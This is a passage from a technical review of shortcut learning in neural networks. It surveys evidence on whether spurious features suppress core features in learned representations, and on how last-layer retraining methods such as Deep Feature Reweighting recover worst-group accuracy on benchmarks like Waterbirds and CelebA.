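Experiments with unlimited data support this reading. Qiu and colleagues trained a two-layer network on a stream of new examples, so it could not rely on memorisation. The core feature was the parity of a set of bits (whether an odd number of them have a given value), and the shortcut was the parity of a smaller set. The shortcut slowed the learning of the core feature, and the delay grew steeply once the shortcut's correlation with the label passed a threshold. The network eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the shortcut was right 99% of the time. With a limited dataset, the slower learning led to worse final performance.

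LaBonte and Muthukumar show that a nearly perfect shortcut can keep a network from learning the core feature within a limited training time. In their two-layer network, the shortcut is a single input and the core feature is the XOR of two others. The weights on both grow at a similar rate at first, but the shortcut has a head start that increases with the square root of the number of inputs. Once the network confidently classifies the examples that the shortcut fits, growth along the XOR directions slows exponentially, and the XOR weights end up not far above their small random starting values. The proof requires the share of examples that the shortcut doesn't fit to shrink towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with a larger, fixed share, some hidden units learned XOR later.

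The best-known theory of the mechanism is less direct evidence about representations. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, define it through *z*\*, the trained network's response to a feature, and *s*, the feature's strength in the data. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

d*z*₂\* / d(*s*₁²) < 0

Pezeshki and colleagues prove that strengthening the first feature weakens the response to the second. Their proof covers two slightly coupled features, the first stronger than the second, in a very wide network whose output is a linear function of its weights. Such a network's internal features hardly change during training, so the theorem is about how much the output depends on a feature, and the second feature could remain decodable throughout. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) adds that Pezeshki and colleagues do not explicitly show the gradients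 diminishing during training.

Pezeshki and colleagues tested a consequence of the theory. If a network's confidence in the easy feature limits how much it learns about the harder one, penalising large scores should help. In their coloured digits, colour agreed with the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. Standard training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images. Training with the penalty reached 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network trained on grey digits. The network still learned the colour, but with less confidence, so the shape could outweigh it. They chose the strength of the penalty with access to the test conditions, so the gain is probably overstated. They also measured only outputs, so the results don't show how much the penalty changed the representation.

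### Suppression without class labels

Contrastive learning makes it easier to study the representation itself because it trains a network without a classifier. The network receives two altered copies of each image, such as two crops with shifted colours, and learns to give them representations that are similar to each other and different from those of other images. If a probe then fails to find a feature, a trained last layer cannot be the cause.

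Chen, Luo and Li (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses*, placed two handwritten digits on a blank canvas. They kept one at 20 × 20 pixels and enlarged the other. These are the accuracies, in percent, with which a linear classifier recognised digits of the smaller size:

| Size of the other digit | 20 × 20 | 40 × 40 | 50 × 50 | 60 × 60 | 80 × 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive training | 98.7 | 98.3 | 87.5 | 24.9 | 20.3 |
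| Supervised training | 99.1 | 99.2 | 99.2 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| No training | 16.5 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.6 | 16.5 |

The large digit was enough to tell the images apart, and after contrastive training the small digit could be decoded with 20.3% accuracy. An untrained network does slightly worse, so by that baseline the network learned almost nothing about the small digit. Its accuracy was 78 points lower than after training on two equally small digits. With a different setting of the loss, accuracy still dropped, but only to 39.9%.

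Even a meaningless feature can have this effect. Chen and colleagues gave each image a random number, stored in extra channels that were identical in both copies. A few bits ruined the representation of the picture itself. Ten bits give 1,024 numbers, which is almost enough to match the copies in a batch of a few hundred images without using the picture. Other contrastive losses and batch sizes did not solve the problem. A variational autoencoder, which has to reconstruct its input, was much less affected.

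Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that, under idealised conditions, the contrastive loss has optimal solutions that keep a given feature and others that discard it completely. A missing feature therefore need not be a sign of poor training. Across 33 networks trained on Trifeature images, those with lower loss tended to represent colour better but shape and texture worse. Making the matching task harder improved the representation of shape and texture at the expense of colour.

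Xue, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?*, identify limited space as one cause. In a linear model whose representation is too small for all the features, the solution with the smallest weights keeps the features that vary most between images and drops the rest. They found the same tendency in deeper networks. They added one random bit to photographs from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, and accuracy on 20 broad categories rose from 23.5% to 57.4% when they made the network and its representation much wider. But they also prove that a relevant feature can disappear from a representation of any size if the alterations made to the images disturb it but leave a highly distinctive irrelevant feature intact.

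In another experiment, Xue and colleagues trained a ResNet with a contrastive loss that used only the 20 broad categories as labels, and probed for the 100 narrower classes. Accuracy on the narrow classes rose for about 200 epochs and then fell to a low value, while accuracy on the broad categories never dropped. The network had learned the finer distinctions and then lost them, which a comparison of only the start and end of training would have missed. But the network didn't need those distinctions to predict the labels, so this resembles the loss of irrelevant features in Hermann and Lampinen's first experiment more than the loss of a core feature.

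That difference limits what we can infer from contrastive learning about shortcuts in classifiers. A contrastive network needs only enough information to tell images apart, while a classifier trained on Waterbirds still makes errors on the mismatched images until it learns the bird or memorises those images. The supervised row of the table shows that a large competing object does not by itself prevent a network from learning a small one.

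### Objections to the evidence

One NeurIPS reviewer of Hermann and Lampinen's paper objected that the experiments never matched the features for difficulty, so the results merely reflected that colour is easier to recognise than shape, and shape easier than texture. Two other reviewers disagreed, because ease of learning was one of the things under study. Testing what happens to harder features requires features that differ in difficulty, but the objection does count against treating the order of colour, shape and texture as a general law.

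Other results count against such a law. A reviewer pointed out that networks trained on natural photographs tend to rely on texture more than shape, the opposite of what Hermann and Lampinen found. Robinson and colleagues trained a ResNet contrastively on the same kind of artificial images and found texture more decodable than shape. Which feature is harder evidently depends on the images, the architecture and the training method.

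The reviewers also worried about scale. A few thousand images is a small training set for AlexNet, and 256 examples is very small for any network. Small datasets make memorisation easier, which may exaggerate how completely a shortcut blocks a harder feature. Hermann and Lampinen had also narrowed AlexNet's fully connected layers, to 29 units each for the Trifeature images, and the contrastive results suggest that narrow layers lose features more readily. Narrow layers can't fully explain the loss, because shape also became less decodable in AlexNet's convolutional output and in ResNet-50, neither of which they had narrowed. They probed only upper layers, and the layer-by-layer measurements of 2025 began to fill that gap.

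The most important qualification is that probes could usually still decode the suppressed features above chance in the image networks, so a new last layer would have some information to use. The harder feature became nearly undecodable only in the XOR experiment, and it was not decodable in the untrained network either. The image and XOR networks also started from random weights, whereas Waterbirds networks usually start from ImageNet weights and may already represent birds.

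## Evidence that harder features are present but ignored by the last layer

In networks trained on ordinary photographs, a feature can have little effect on the answers and still be easy to read from the activations, which is a different pattern from suppression.

### Shape information in networks that classify by texture

Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify images by texture, while people classify them by shape. The usual test uses 1,200 images that combine one of 16 object shapes with the texture of a different object, also from a set of 16, such as a knife with the skin of an elephant. A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, counting only answers that match either the shape or the texture.

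In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) measured a shape bias of 37.5% for AlexNet and 28.4% for ResNet-50. They then froze both networks and fitted linear probes to decode shape and texture, with chance accuracy at 6.25%. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the probes decoded shape more accurately than texture (77.9% against 65.6%), although the network mostly answered by texture. In ResNet-50's last convolutional output, they decoded shape with 66.2% accuracy and texture with 80.9%.

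These figures somewhat overstate what a new last layer could use, because some of the shape information was lost before reaching it. Shape became less decodable in AlexNet's fully connected layers, and also in ResNet-50 when it averaged its activations over all positions in the image, the final step before the last layer.

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, estimated how many of the 2,048 entries in ResNet-50's representation encode shape and how many encode texture. They took pairs of images that shared only a shape or only a texture, and checked which entries had correlated values across the pairs. This gave 349 entries for shape and 692 for texture. The shape count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network that can only see patches 9 pixels wide, and so can't see the shape of a whole object, still scored 276 for shape.

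Their second measurement is more convincing. They froze the network and trained a small read-out module on its activations to draw the outlines of objects. The score is the overlap between the drawn and true regions, divided by the total area they cover. With a three-layer read-out, the ImageNet network scored 79.8%, an untrained network 58.0%, and a network trained end to end for the task 82.2%. With a single layer, which is closer to a linear probe, the scores were 70.6%, 48.0% and 80.2%. Training on ImageNet made outlines far easier to read out than in the untrained network. But the ImageNet network scored only 45.7% on images with replaced textures, so the read-out relied partly on natural textures to find outlines.

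### Birds without their backgrounds

Texture and shape are both legitimate clues to what a photograph shows, so these experiments are only indirectly about shortcuts. Kirichenko and colleagues asked the same question about Waterbirds, where only the bird determines the label. They generated versions of the dataset in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of the training images, and trained a ResNet-50 on each, starting from ImageNet weights. They then tested the networks on ordinary images and on the same birds against plain grey. These are the worst-group accuracies, in percent:

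| Training images | Ordinary test images | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| Background matches 100% of the time | 38.4 | 94.0 |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2 | 95.5 |

The network in the third row was trained on no images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, and it misclassified most of the birds in its worst group. With the background removed, it classified birds about as well as a network trained with no shortcut.

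The second toy network, with its score of *s* + 0.1*c*, behaves in the same way. If a grey background sets *s* to zero, the score is 0.1*c*, which always has the right sign even though the weight on the core feature is small. The first toy network, whose core entry was always zero, would do no better than chance. This test involved no retraining, so the original last layer must already have used the bird, but given it too little weight to override the background.

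The network in the bottom row was trained only on birds against grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the shortcut. It still scored only 75.2% on ordinary images, hardly better than the network trained at 95%. Unfamiliar backgrounds can therefore lower accuracy by themselves, and not every error on a mismatched image is due to a learned link between background and label.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to classify the background and the bird became the shortcut. When bird and background were perfectly correlated in training, worst-group accuracy was 36.1% on ordinary images and 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. So in both versions of the task, the shortcut interfered with the other feature, but the network could still recognize that feature when the shortcut was absent.

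All of these networks started from ImageNet weights, so their bird features may predate Waterbirds. The next experiments don't have that problem.

### Networks that score zero in their worst group

Shah and colleagues found that networks completely ignored a photograph when a handwritten digit above it was enough to predict the class. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with three kinds of stacked image, which they call Dominoes. The top half was a zero or a one. The bottom half, which always determined the label, was a seven or a nine in the first kind, a coat or a dress in the second, and a car or a truck in the third. The digit on top agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images. They trained a ResNet-20 on each dataset from random weights.

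At 100%, the networks relied only on the top digit and had 0% worst-group accuracy. Blacking out the top half is a poor test here, because a network may classify an empty half as a one, which has fewer white pixels than a zero. So Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the frozen representation, using data with equal numbers of all four top-bottom combinations, and measured its worst-group accuracy on new images.

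When the digit predicted the label correctly 95% or 99% of the time, this classifier recovered the core feature almost as well as a network trained on the bottom halves alone, in all three datasets. At 100%, it still did well on the two easier pairings, reaching 99% on sevens and nines. But on cars and trucks, the combination Shah and colleagues had studied, it did only about as well as a classifier fitted to a network that had seen only the digits, which scored 61.4%. In that case, the harder feature was largely missing from the network's representation, rather than well represented and ignored.

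Results for coloured digits show how gradually one condition shades into the other. The task was to sort digits into five classes (zero or one, two or three, and so on), and each class had a colour that accompanied it with a set probability. The network was a small convolutional one. After standard training, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted its last layer on digits with random colours. Without any correlation, standard training reached 94.5% in the worst group. With a correlation, these were the results, in percent:

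| Colour agrees with the class | 80% | 90% | 95% | 99.5% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 85.1 | 66.0 | 40.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| New last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 | 91.6 | 80.4 | 77.3 |

Changing only the last layer thus raised one network's worst-group accuracy from 0% to 80.4%. But the bottom row also falls from left to right. The new last layer was trained on the same data in every column, so the decline must come from the extractor. As the shortcut became more reliable, the representation of the digits got somewhat worse, and the old last layer's use of it got much worse.

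### Deep Feature Reweighting, step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues turned this decoding test into a method of repair, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR). In its main version it works as follows.

1. Train the whole network in the standard way, on the ordinary training data. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the last layer, freeze the extractor, and compute the representation of every image in a held-out set whose groups are known.
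3. Balance the held-out set by keeping every example of the smallest group and drawing equally many at random from each of the others.
4. Standardise each entry of the representation to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
5. Fit a logistic regression with an ℓ1 penalty, which charges for the absolute size of each weight.
6. Repeat the balancing and fitting ten times with different random draws, and average the ten sets of weights.

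For two classes, with *y* equal to +1 or −1 and *ẽ*(*x*) as the standardised representation, the fifth step minimises

mean of log(1 + e^(−*y*(*w* · *ẽ*(*x*) + *b*))) + λ(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …)

Balancing the groups removes the benefit of using the shortcut. In the toy example with four equal groups, any weight on the background raises the correct label's score in the two matched groups and lowers it by the same amount in the two mismatched ones. The decrease adds more to the logistic loss than the increase removes, so the best weight on the background is zero.

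The penalty is needed because the balanced sets are small. On Waterbirds, DFR fits 2,048 weights to about 500 images, so a classifier can separate those images by accident. The ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy after DFR was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. Averaging helps for a similar reason. On CelebA, averaging three fits raised worst-group accuracy to 88.6%, from about 85% for a single fit.

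Fitting the last layer also works better with examples the extractor has not seen. When Kirichenko and colleagues drew the balanced set from the training data, the result fell from 92.9% to 90.2% on Waterbirds, from 88.3% to 80.7% on CelebA, and from 70.1% to 58.0% on CivilComments. An extractor that has already fitted the few mismatched training examples represents them differently from new mismatched examples, so a last layer fitted to the training examples works poorly on new ones.

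They tested this explanation by leaving the minority groups out of the extractor's training data and using them only to train the last layer. On CelebA, the result rose to 89.0%, even though the extractor's training data included no blond men. On CivilComments, a model trained in the standard way without the minority groups scored 8.4% in the worst group, and a new last layer raised this to 66.5%.

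### Results on the benchmarks

The table gives accuracies in percent for the main version of DFR. Sagawa and colleagues introduced group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) together with Waterbirds. Group DRO trains the whole network to minimise the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and it needs group labels for all the training data.

| Dataset | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard training | Average, DFR |
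|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 91.4 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 88.9 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 77.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 69.9 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Refitting one linear layer did about as well as retraining the entire network with a specialised objective, except on MultiNLI, where it was three points worse. Average accuracy fell because the averages weight each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut is usually right. A classifier that stops using the shortcut therefore gets some examples wrong that the shortcut would have gotten right.

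The comparison isn't quite even, because group DRO used the held-out data only to choose its settings, while DFR also fitted its last layer to that data. This calls for caution about which method is better. It matters less for judging what the representation contains, because a last layer can only use information that the extractor outputs.

Kirichenko and colleagues also refitted more of the network on the same balanced data, and the results suggest that the last layer was the right place to intervene. Accuracy on Waterbirds was 93.1% whether they refitted the last layer or the last two, 90.7% when they refitted the last block of layers, and 35.6% when they trained all layers from scratch. If the extractor had not represented the bird, refitting more of it should have improved accuracy, though a few hundred images may be too few for the benefit to appear.

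They also varied the settings of the original training. Across eight configurations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before DFR and from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The spread fell from 52 points to five, so most of the original difference in accuracy came from the networks' last layers.

### Backgrounds and textures in ImageNet

The benchmarks are designed to make shortcuts visible, so Kirichenko and colleagues also tried DFR on networks trained on ImageNet. To study the effect of backgrounds, they used a subset of ImageNet photographs sorted into nine broad classes. They fitted one last layer to ordinary photographs, as a reference, and another to images that paired each object with a random background.

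To measure how much each classifier used the background, they replaced the background of each test image with seven others, including paintings and plain colours. The prediction stayed the same for 87.5% of images with the reference classifier and 92.4% with the other. Fitting the last layer to a mixture of both kinds of image gave 93.1%. Accuracy on ordinary photographs dropped only slightly, as expected, because the background in an ordinary photograph helps identify the object.

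For textures they used a version of ImageNet in which style transfer replaces the original textures, so that shape is the main remaining clue. They compared refitting the last layer with training the whole ResNet-50:

| Extractor trained on | Last layer trained on | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Photographs | 21.4 | 76.0 |
| Photographs | Both | 30.6 | 74.5 |
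| Photographs | Stylised images | 34.0 | 65.1 |
| Both | Both | 34.7 | 74.6 |
| Stylised images | Stylised images | 81.4 | 60.3 |

Refitting the last layer on stylised images raised the shape bias by almost 13 points, while training the whole network on those images raised it by 60. The last layer had 1.2 million stylised images, so a shortage of data can't explain the difference. The extractor trained on photographs apparently did not encode enough shape information in a form that a linear layer could use. The counts by Islam and colleagues support this interpretation. Training on stylised images alone raised the number of entries assigned to shape from 349 to 536 and lowered the number assigned to texture from 692 to 477.

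When the training data included both kinds of image, the limit was much less visible. Refitting the last layer gave a shape bias of 30.6%, and training the whole network gave 34.7%. An extractor may develop much better shape features only when texture stops being useful.

Kirichenko and colleagues also cite a ResNet-50 trained on both kinds of image and then on photographs alone. In earlier work, it had transferred better than the standard network to another vision task that depends on shape, yet its shape bias was 20.5%, slightly below the standard network's. They take this as a sign that a last layer can favour texture even when good shape features are available. However, its shape features may not be better than the standard network's, because Islam and colleagues recovered outlines slightly less well from a network trained in this way (77.8%) than from the standard one (79.8%).

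### What specialised training improves

If standard training already produces adequate features, it is natural to ask what group DRO contributes. Its good results might come from a better representation of the bird, or merely from a better last layer. Izmailov and colleagues separated the two by applying DFR to both kinds of network. With the last layer refitted in the same way each time, any remaining difference reflects the extractors. These are the worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, in percent:

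| Training method | Before DFR | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 68.8 | 91.1 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 | 90.0 |

A gap of almost 22 points disappeared, and standard training finished slightly ahead. Izmailov and colleagues made the comparison on six datasets, including satellite images and chest X-rays, and also tested two simpler methods that give rare groups or rare classes more weight in the loss. After DFR, none of the specialised methods beat standard training by more than one or two points on any dataset. On the X-rays they could test only class weighting, because the training images had no group labels.

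DFR also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the held-out and test data came from later years than the training data. The last layers of these networks must already have been close to the best that their representations allowed.

Early stopping, which ends training when worst-group accuracy on held-out data is at its best, worked in much the same way. Many group DRO networks became less accurate on their worst group as training went on, but DFR recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the extractor had kept the information. On CelebA, networks trained without weight decay had the lowest worst-group accuracy before DFR, about five points below the best setting, but the highest after it. Judging the features by the networks' own answers would therefore have ranked these extractors in the wrong order.

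Standard training may not yield the best possible representation, since it and group DRO started from the same pretrained weights and could share the same gaps. But the comparison shows that a method's success in the worst group is poor evidence that it taught the network better features. Izmailov and colleagues found that the choice of architecture and pretraining affected the result after DFR far more than the choice among these training methods.

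### Two other groups reach a similar result

Menon, Rawat and Kumar (2021) had already asked this question in *Overparameterisation and Worst-Case Generalisation* about networks with far more weights than training examples, which often do well on average but badly on rare groups. They tested two corrections on Waterbirds and CelebA that leave the feature extractor unchanged, and found both competitive with changing the training itself.

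One was to retrain the last layer on data with fewer examples from the dominant groups. The other kept the old last layer and only changed the score needed for a particular answer, setting a separate threshold for each value of the shortcut. In the second toy network, a waterbird scored 1.1 on water and −0.9 on land, and a landbird scored 0.9 on water and −1.1 on land. If we answer "waterbird" above 1 when the background is water and above −1 when it is land, we classify all four groups correctly. No thresholds could do this for the first toy network, because both birds get the same score on the same background.

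The success of this correction is therefore strong evidence that the core feature was present but neglected, since information about it had reached the output as well as the representation. The correction is awkward to use because it requires knowing the background of every new image. Menon and colleagues also found that, after correction, larger networks could do better in the worst group, so size was not the cause of the failure.

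Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, studied a related problem in which a network learns from several collections of images, or domains, and then has to classify images from a new one. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on the training domains in the standard way, froze it, and fitted a new last layer to images from all domains, including the one held back for testing. They call this "cheating" because data from the new domain is supposed to be unavailable during training. Their aim was to measure the quality of the features, as a probe does.

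The new last layer beat the best existing methods by 10 to 15 percentage points. It usually came close to a network trained end to end on all the domains, though the gap was about five points in a few cases. The same procedure did not reliably work on pretrained features that had not been fine-tuned, so standard training on the task contributed to the result. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is finding a robust linear classifier, and they propose one that rescales each domain's features to a common mean and covariance before fitting.

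This is weaker evidence about core features than DFR's results. A last layer fitted to the test domain can use any property that predicts the label there, including a shortcut specific to that domain. DFR instead fits the last layer to balanced data, in which the known shortcut doesn't predict the label. Rosenfeld and colleagues themselves note that a sufficient representation doesn't have to consist of meaningful features.

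### Reconciling these results with suppression

Hermann and Lampinen found that training can make a predictive feature less decodable, and in one experiment nearly undecodable. Kirichenko and colleagues agree that one can construct data on which training suppresses a predictive feature, but they argue that standard training still represents the core feature well in many difficult and practically relevant cases. They conclude from the Dominoes images that the core feature remains decodable with high accuracy if the shortcut is not perfectly reliable, or if the two features differ less in difficulty than a digit and a photograph do.

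The division between constructed and practical data explains only part of the difference. Stacked images and coloured digits are as artificial as red triangles, and the networks trained on them mostly kept the core feature. The more specific rule also has an exception, because probes in the XOR experiment could not reliably find the XOR even when the easy feature was well short of perfect. But that network had very few training examples, and the XOR sometimes predicted the wrong label, whereas the bottom half of a Dominoes image always predicts the right one. The amount of data and the reliability of the core feature seem to matter as much as the strength of the shortcut.

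The two groups also used different baselines. Hermann and Lampinen compared how well a feature could be decoded from the trained network and from the untrained one, while Kirichenko and colleagues compared the accuracy of a new last layer with that of a network trained without the shortcut. The same feature could therefore count as suppressed under the first baseline and well learned under the second.

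## Whether successful retraining shows that training preserved the feature

A new last layer raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%, and it is tempting to conclude that standard training had represented the birds well all along. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A new linear layer, fitted to the network's frozen activations, classifies the worst group well.
2. The new layer can use only information that the activations contain.
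3. The network learned that information, or kept it, while it trained on data with the shortcut.
4. Therefore the shortcut did not suppress the core feature.

The second premise is true by construction because the layer has no other input. The first and third are empirical claims that hold on some datasets but not others.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a feature can be suppressed and still be decodable. On the coloured digits, for example, a new last layer became less accurate as the colour became more reliable, but it was always more accurate than the old one.

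### Where the bird features came from

To find out how much of a representation comes from pretraining, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the new layer to three versions of ResNet-50: one with ImageNet weights and no further training, one trained on the benchmark from random weights, and the usual one with both. Izmailov and colleagues did the same on MultiNLI with BERT, whose pretraining data are books and Wikipedia. These are the worst-group accuracies with a new last layer, in percent:

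| Dataset | Pretraining only | Training on the dataset only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.7 | 53.9 | 92.9 |
| CelebA | 73.1 | 85.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 37.4 | 45.4 | 73.8 |

On Waterbirds, a feature extractor that had never trained on the dataset came within about four points of the full result. Training from random weights gave 53.9%, barely better than random guessing. So the network acquired most of its bird features before training on Waterbirds and kept them during that training.

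With stronger pretraining, the four-point gain nearly disappears. Izmailov and colleagues fitted a new last layer to ConvNext Large, a more recent image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet that has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes. With the new layer, the network scored 94.0% when the rest of it had not been trained on Waterbirds and 94.3% when it had. They warn against using Waterbirds as a main measure of how well a method learns features.

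Kirichenko and colleagues also trained an extractor on Waterbirds without any mismatched images, then used those images only to fit the last layer, and got 89.9%. ImageNet features alone give 88.7%, so the extractor may have learned nothing about birds from the Waterbirds training data, in which the background was always enough to predict the label.

The low score from random weights is not good evidence of suppression either. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute it to the small training set, since 4,795 images are few for learning to recognise birds from scratch. Testing whether the shortcut lowered the score further would require training another network from random weights on the same number of images with balanced backgrounds.

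The order is reversed on CelebA, which has about 34 times as many training images. Training from random weights gave 85.0%, 12 points more than ImageNet features, so the network learned to represent hair colour from data in which gender was a shortcut. A comparison with an untrained network is missing, and a probe can sometimes decode colour even from one. But an untrained network would have to do much better than ImageNet features to explain the result.

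On MultiNLI, the new layer did little better with BERT's pretrained representation than the one-third accuracy expected from guessing among three classes. Training on the task doubled the score, but only when the network started from pretrained weights. The shortcut also became easier to decode, as the worst-group accuracy of a new layer trained to detect negation words rose from 69.9% to 83.6%. In this case, learning the shortcut did not prevent the network from learning the core feature.

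Kirichenko and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the whole ImageNet-pretrained network on the small balanced set, without the biased data, and reached 89.3% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA. Training on the biased data first and then replacing the last layer gave about four points more on each, so training on data with a shortcut helped, even on Waterbirds.

Longer training did not erode the core feature either. When Izmailov and colleagues refitted the last layer at different stages of standard training, worst-group accuracy was close to its best within five epochs on every dataset and then stayed roughly constant. Xue and colleagues, by contrast, saw a contrastive network learn finer distinctions and then lose them.

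### What a network can do after seeing only the shortcut

The networks trained on Dominoes images started from random weights, so pretraining can't explain their results. Another possible explanation is that features a network learns for the shortcut also happen to work for the core feature.

To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on only the top halves of images, which show a zero or a one. They then fitted a new last layer to classify the bottom halves of complete images. Although the network had never trained on a bottom half, the new layer reached 92.5% accuracy on sevens and nines and 92.1% on coats and dresses. On cars and trucks it reached only 61.4%. Detectors for strokes and edges probably carry over from one simple shape to another, but they help little in telling a car from a truck.

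A score of 92% on coats and dresses is therefore no evidence that a network learned anything about clothes. When the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, the new layer beat this control on all three pairings, so those networks had learned about the bottom half. When the digit always agreed, only the network trained on sevens and nines clearly beat it, scoring 99% against 92%. That network had learned to represent a digit it didn't need, which its original last layer ignored completely.

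The control weakens the claim by Kirichenko and colleagues that, if the core feature and the shortcut are close enough in difficulty, a new layer can decode the core feature accurately even after training with a perfect shortcut. Coats and dresses were easy to decode from a network trained this way, but no easier than from a network trained only on images of the digits zero and one, so by that baseline the first network failed to learn the core feature.

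### A new layer that still depends on the shortcut

High worst-group accuracy doesn't guarantee that the new layer has stopped using the shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions, which a network had to sort into malignant and benign. Nearly half of the benign photographs show a coloured patch stuck to the patient's skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To create the missing group, they added patches to half of the malignant images in the validation and test sets. These are the accuracies of a pretrained ResNet-50, in percent:

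| Group | Standard training | New last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that scores on malignant lesions without a patch, the worst group before retraining, rose by 21 points. A different group was worst after retraining, so the lowest group score rose by only 13 points.

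Even that overstates the new layer's improvement. Among images without a patch, the mean of the accuracies on malignant and benign lesions rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. The new layer mostly exchanged errors on malignant lesions for errors on benign ones, which could happen just by moving the threshold between them. The training set had more than seven benign images for every malignant one, which could explain why the original threshold favoured "benign". For birds on land, the mean of the two class accuracies in Le and colleagues' Waterbirds network rose from 86.2% to 94.1%, which is harder to explain by a shift in threshold.

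Le and colleagues then examined which parts of each image contributed to the prediction. In some images with a patch, the lesion now accounted for nearly all of the activation, but in others the patch still contributed. They found a likely reason in the individual entries of the representation. Some entries responded mainly to patches or other irrelevant areas, and the new layer gave those a weight of zero. Others responded to lesions, and a third kind responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one. A last layer has one weight per entry, so it must keep or discard both signals together.

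They caution that their findings may not extend to other datasets and that the activation maps may be inaccurate. They also don't determine whether the logistic regression or the representation is at fault. The balanced data may also have contained a new shortcut. Malignant lesions with patches were much easier to classify than those without, but they should have been harder if a patch still pushed predictions towards "benign". Every patch on a malignant lesion in these data was added by computer and every patch on a benign one was real, so the new layer may have learned to tell the two kinds of patch apart.

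Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the remaining dependence directly, on Dominoes images with photographs as the core feature. They replaced one half of an image at a time and recorded how much the network's output changed. Their measure is the core half's share of the total effect:

core effect = mean of *E*(core) / (*E*(core) + *E*(shortcut))

A network trained without the correlation scored 95.6%, and one trained with it scored 69.9%. Fitting a new last layer raised the second network's score to 81.6%, closing just under half of the gap.

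Chew and Wang trace much of the problem to the averaging step just before the last layer. The final convolutional layer produces a grid of activations for each entry of the representation. The digit and the photograph often activate different positions in that grid, but averaging merges them into one number. When Chew and Wang replaced the average with a trainable module that weights the positions, and kept the convolutional layers frozen, the core effect rose to 95.2%. The network therefore held the two signals in separable form one step before the representation. On coloured digits, where the digit and its colour occupy the same positions, the module did no better than DFR.

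The first premise is still true, because good accuracy in every group requires information that distinguishes the classes when the shortcut is the same. But that information doesn't have to be the intended core feature, and the classifier doesn't have to rely on it alone.

### A low score can be the classifier's fault

The new layer can also understate what the activations contain. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show that linear classifiers have a preference of their own for features with large variance. Logistic regression often includes a penalty on the squared size of the weights. If *v*ₖ is the effect on the score of moving one standard deviation along direction *k* of the representation, and λₖ is the variance in that direction, the penalty is proportional to

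*v*₁²/λ₁ + *v*₂²/λ₂ + …

When squared weights are penalised, a direction with a hundredth of the variance incurs a hundred times the penalty for the same effect on the score. If the background varies more strongly in the representation than the bird does, the classifier will rely more on the background even when both are easy to read.

Whitening removes this preference by transforming the representation so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated. It needs no labels and leaves the extractor unchanged. For an ordinary linear probe on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 13.5 points higher with whitening than with no preprocessing, and 23.6 points higher than with standardising each entry separately. Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference to DFR on CelebA or MultiNLI.

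If a new layer succeeds, a linear classifier can recover at least as much from the representation as that layer did. A failure is harder to interpret, because researchers may have fitted the layer poorly.

### Why retraining helps at all

LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 that retraining the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. If balance did not cause the improvement, something about the representation or the fitting must have. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues tried to explain the improvement in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025), and rejected their first explanation.

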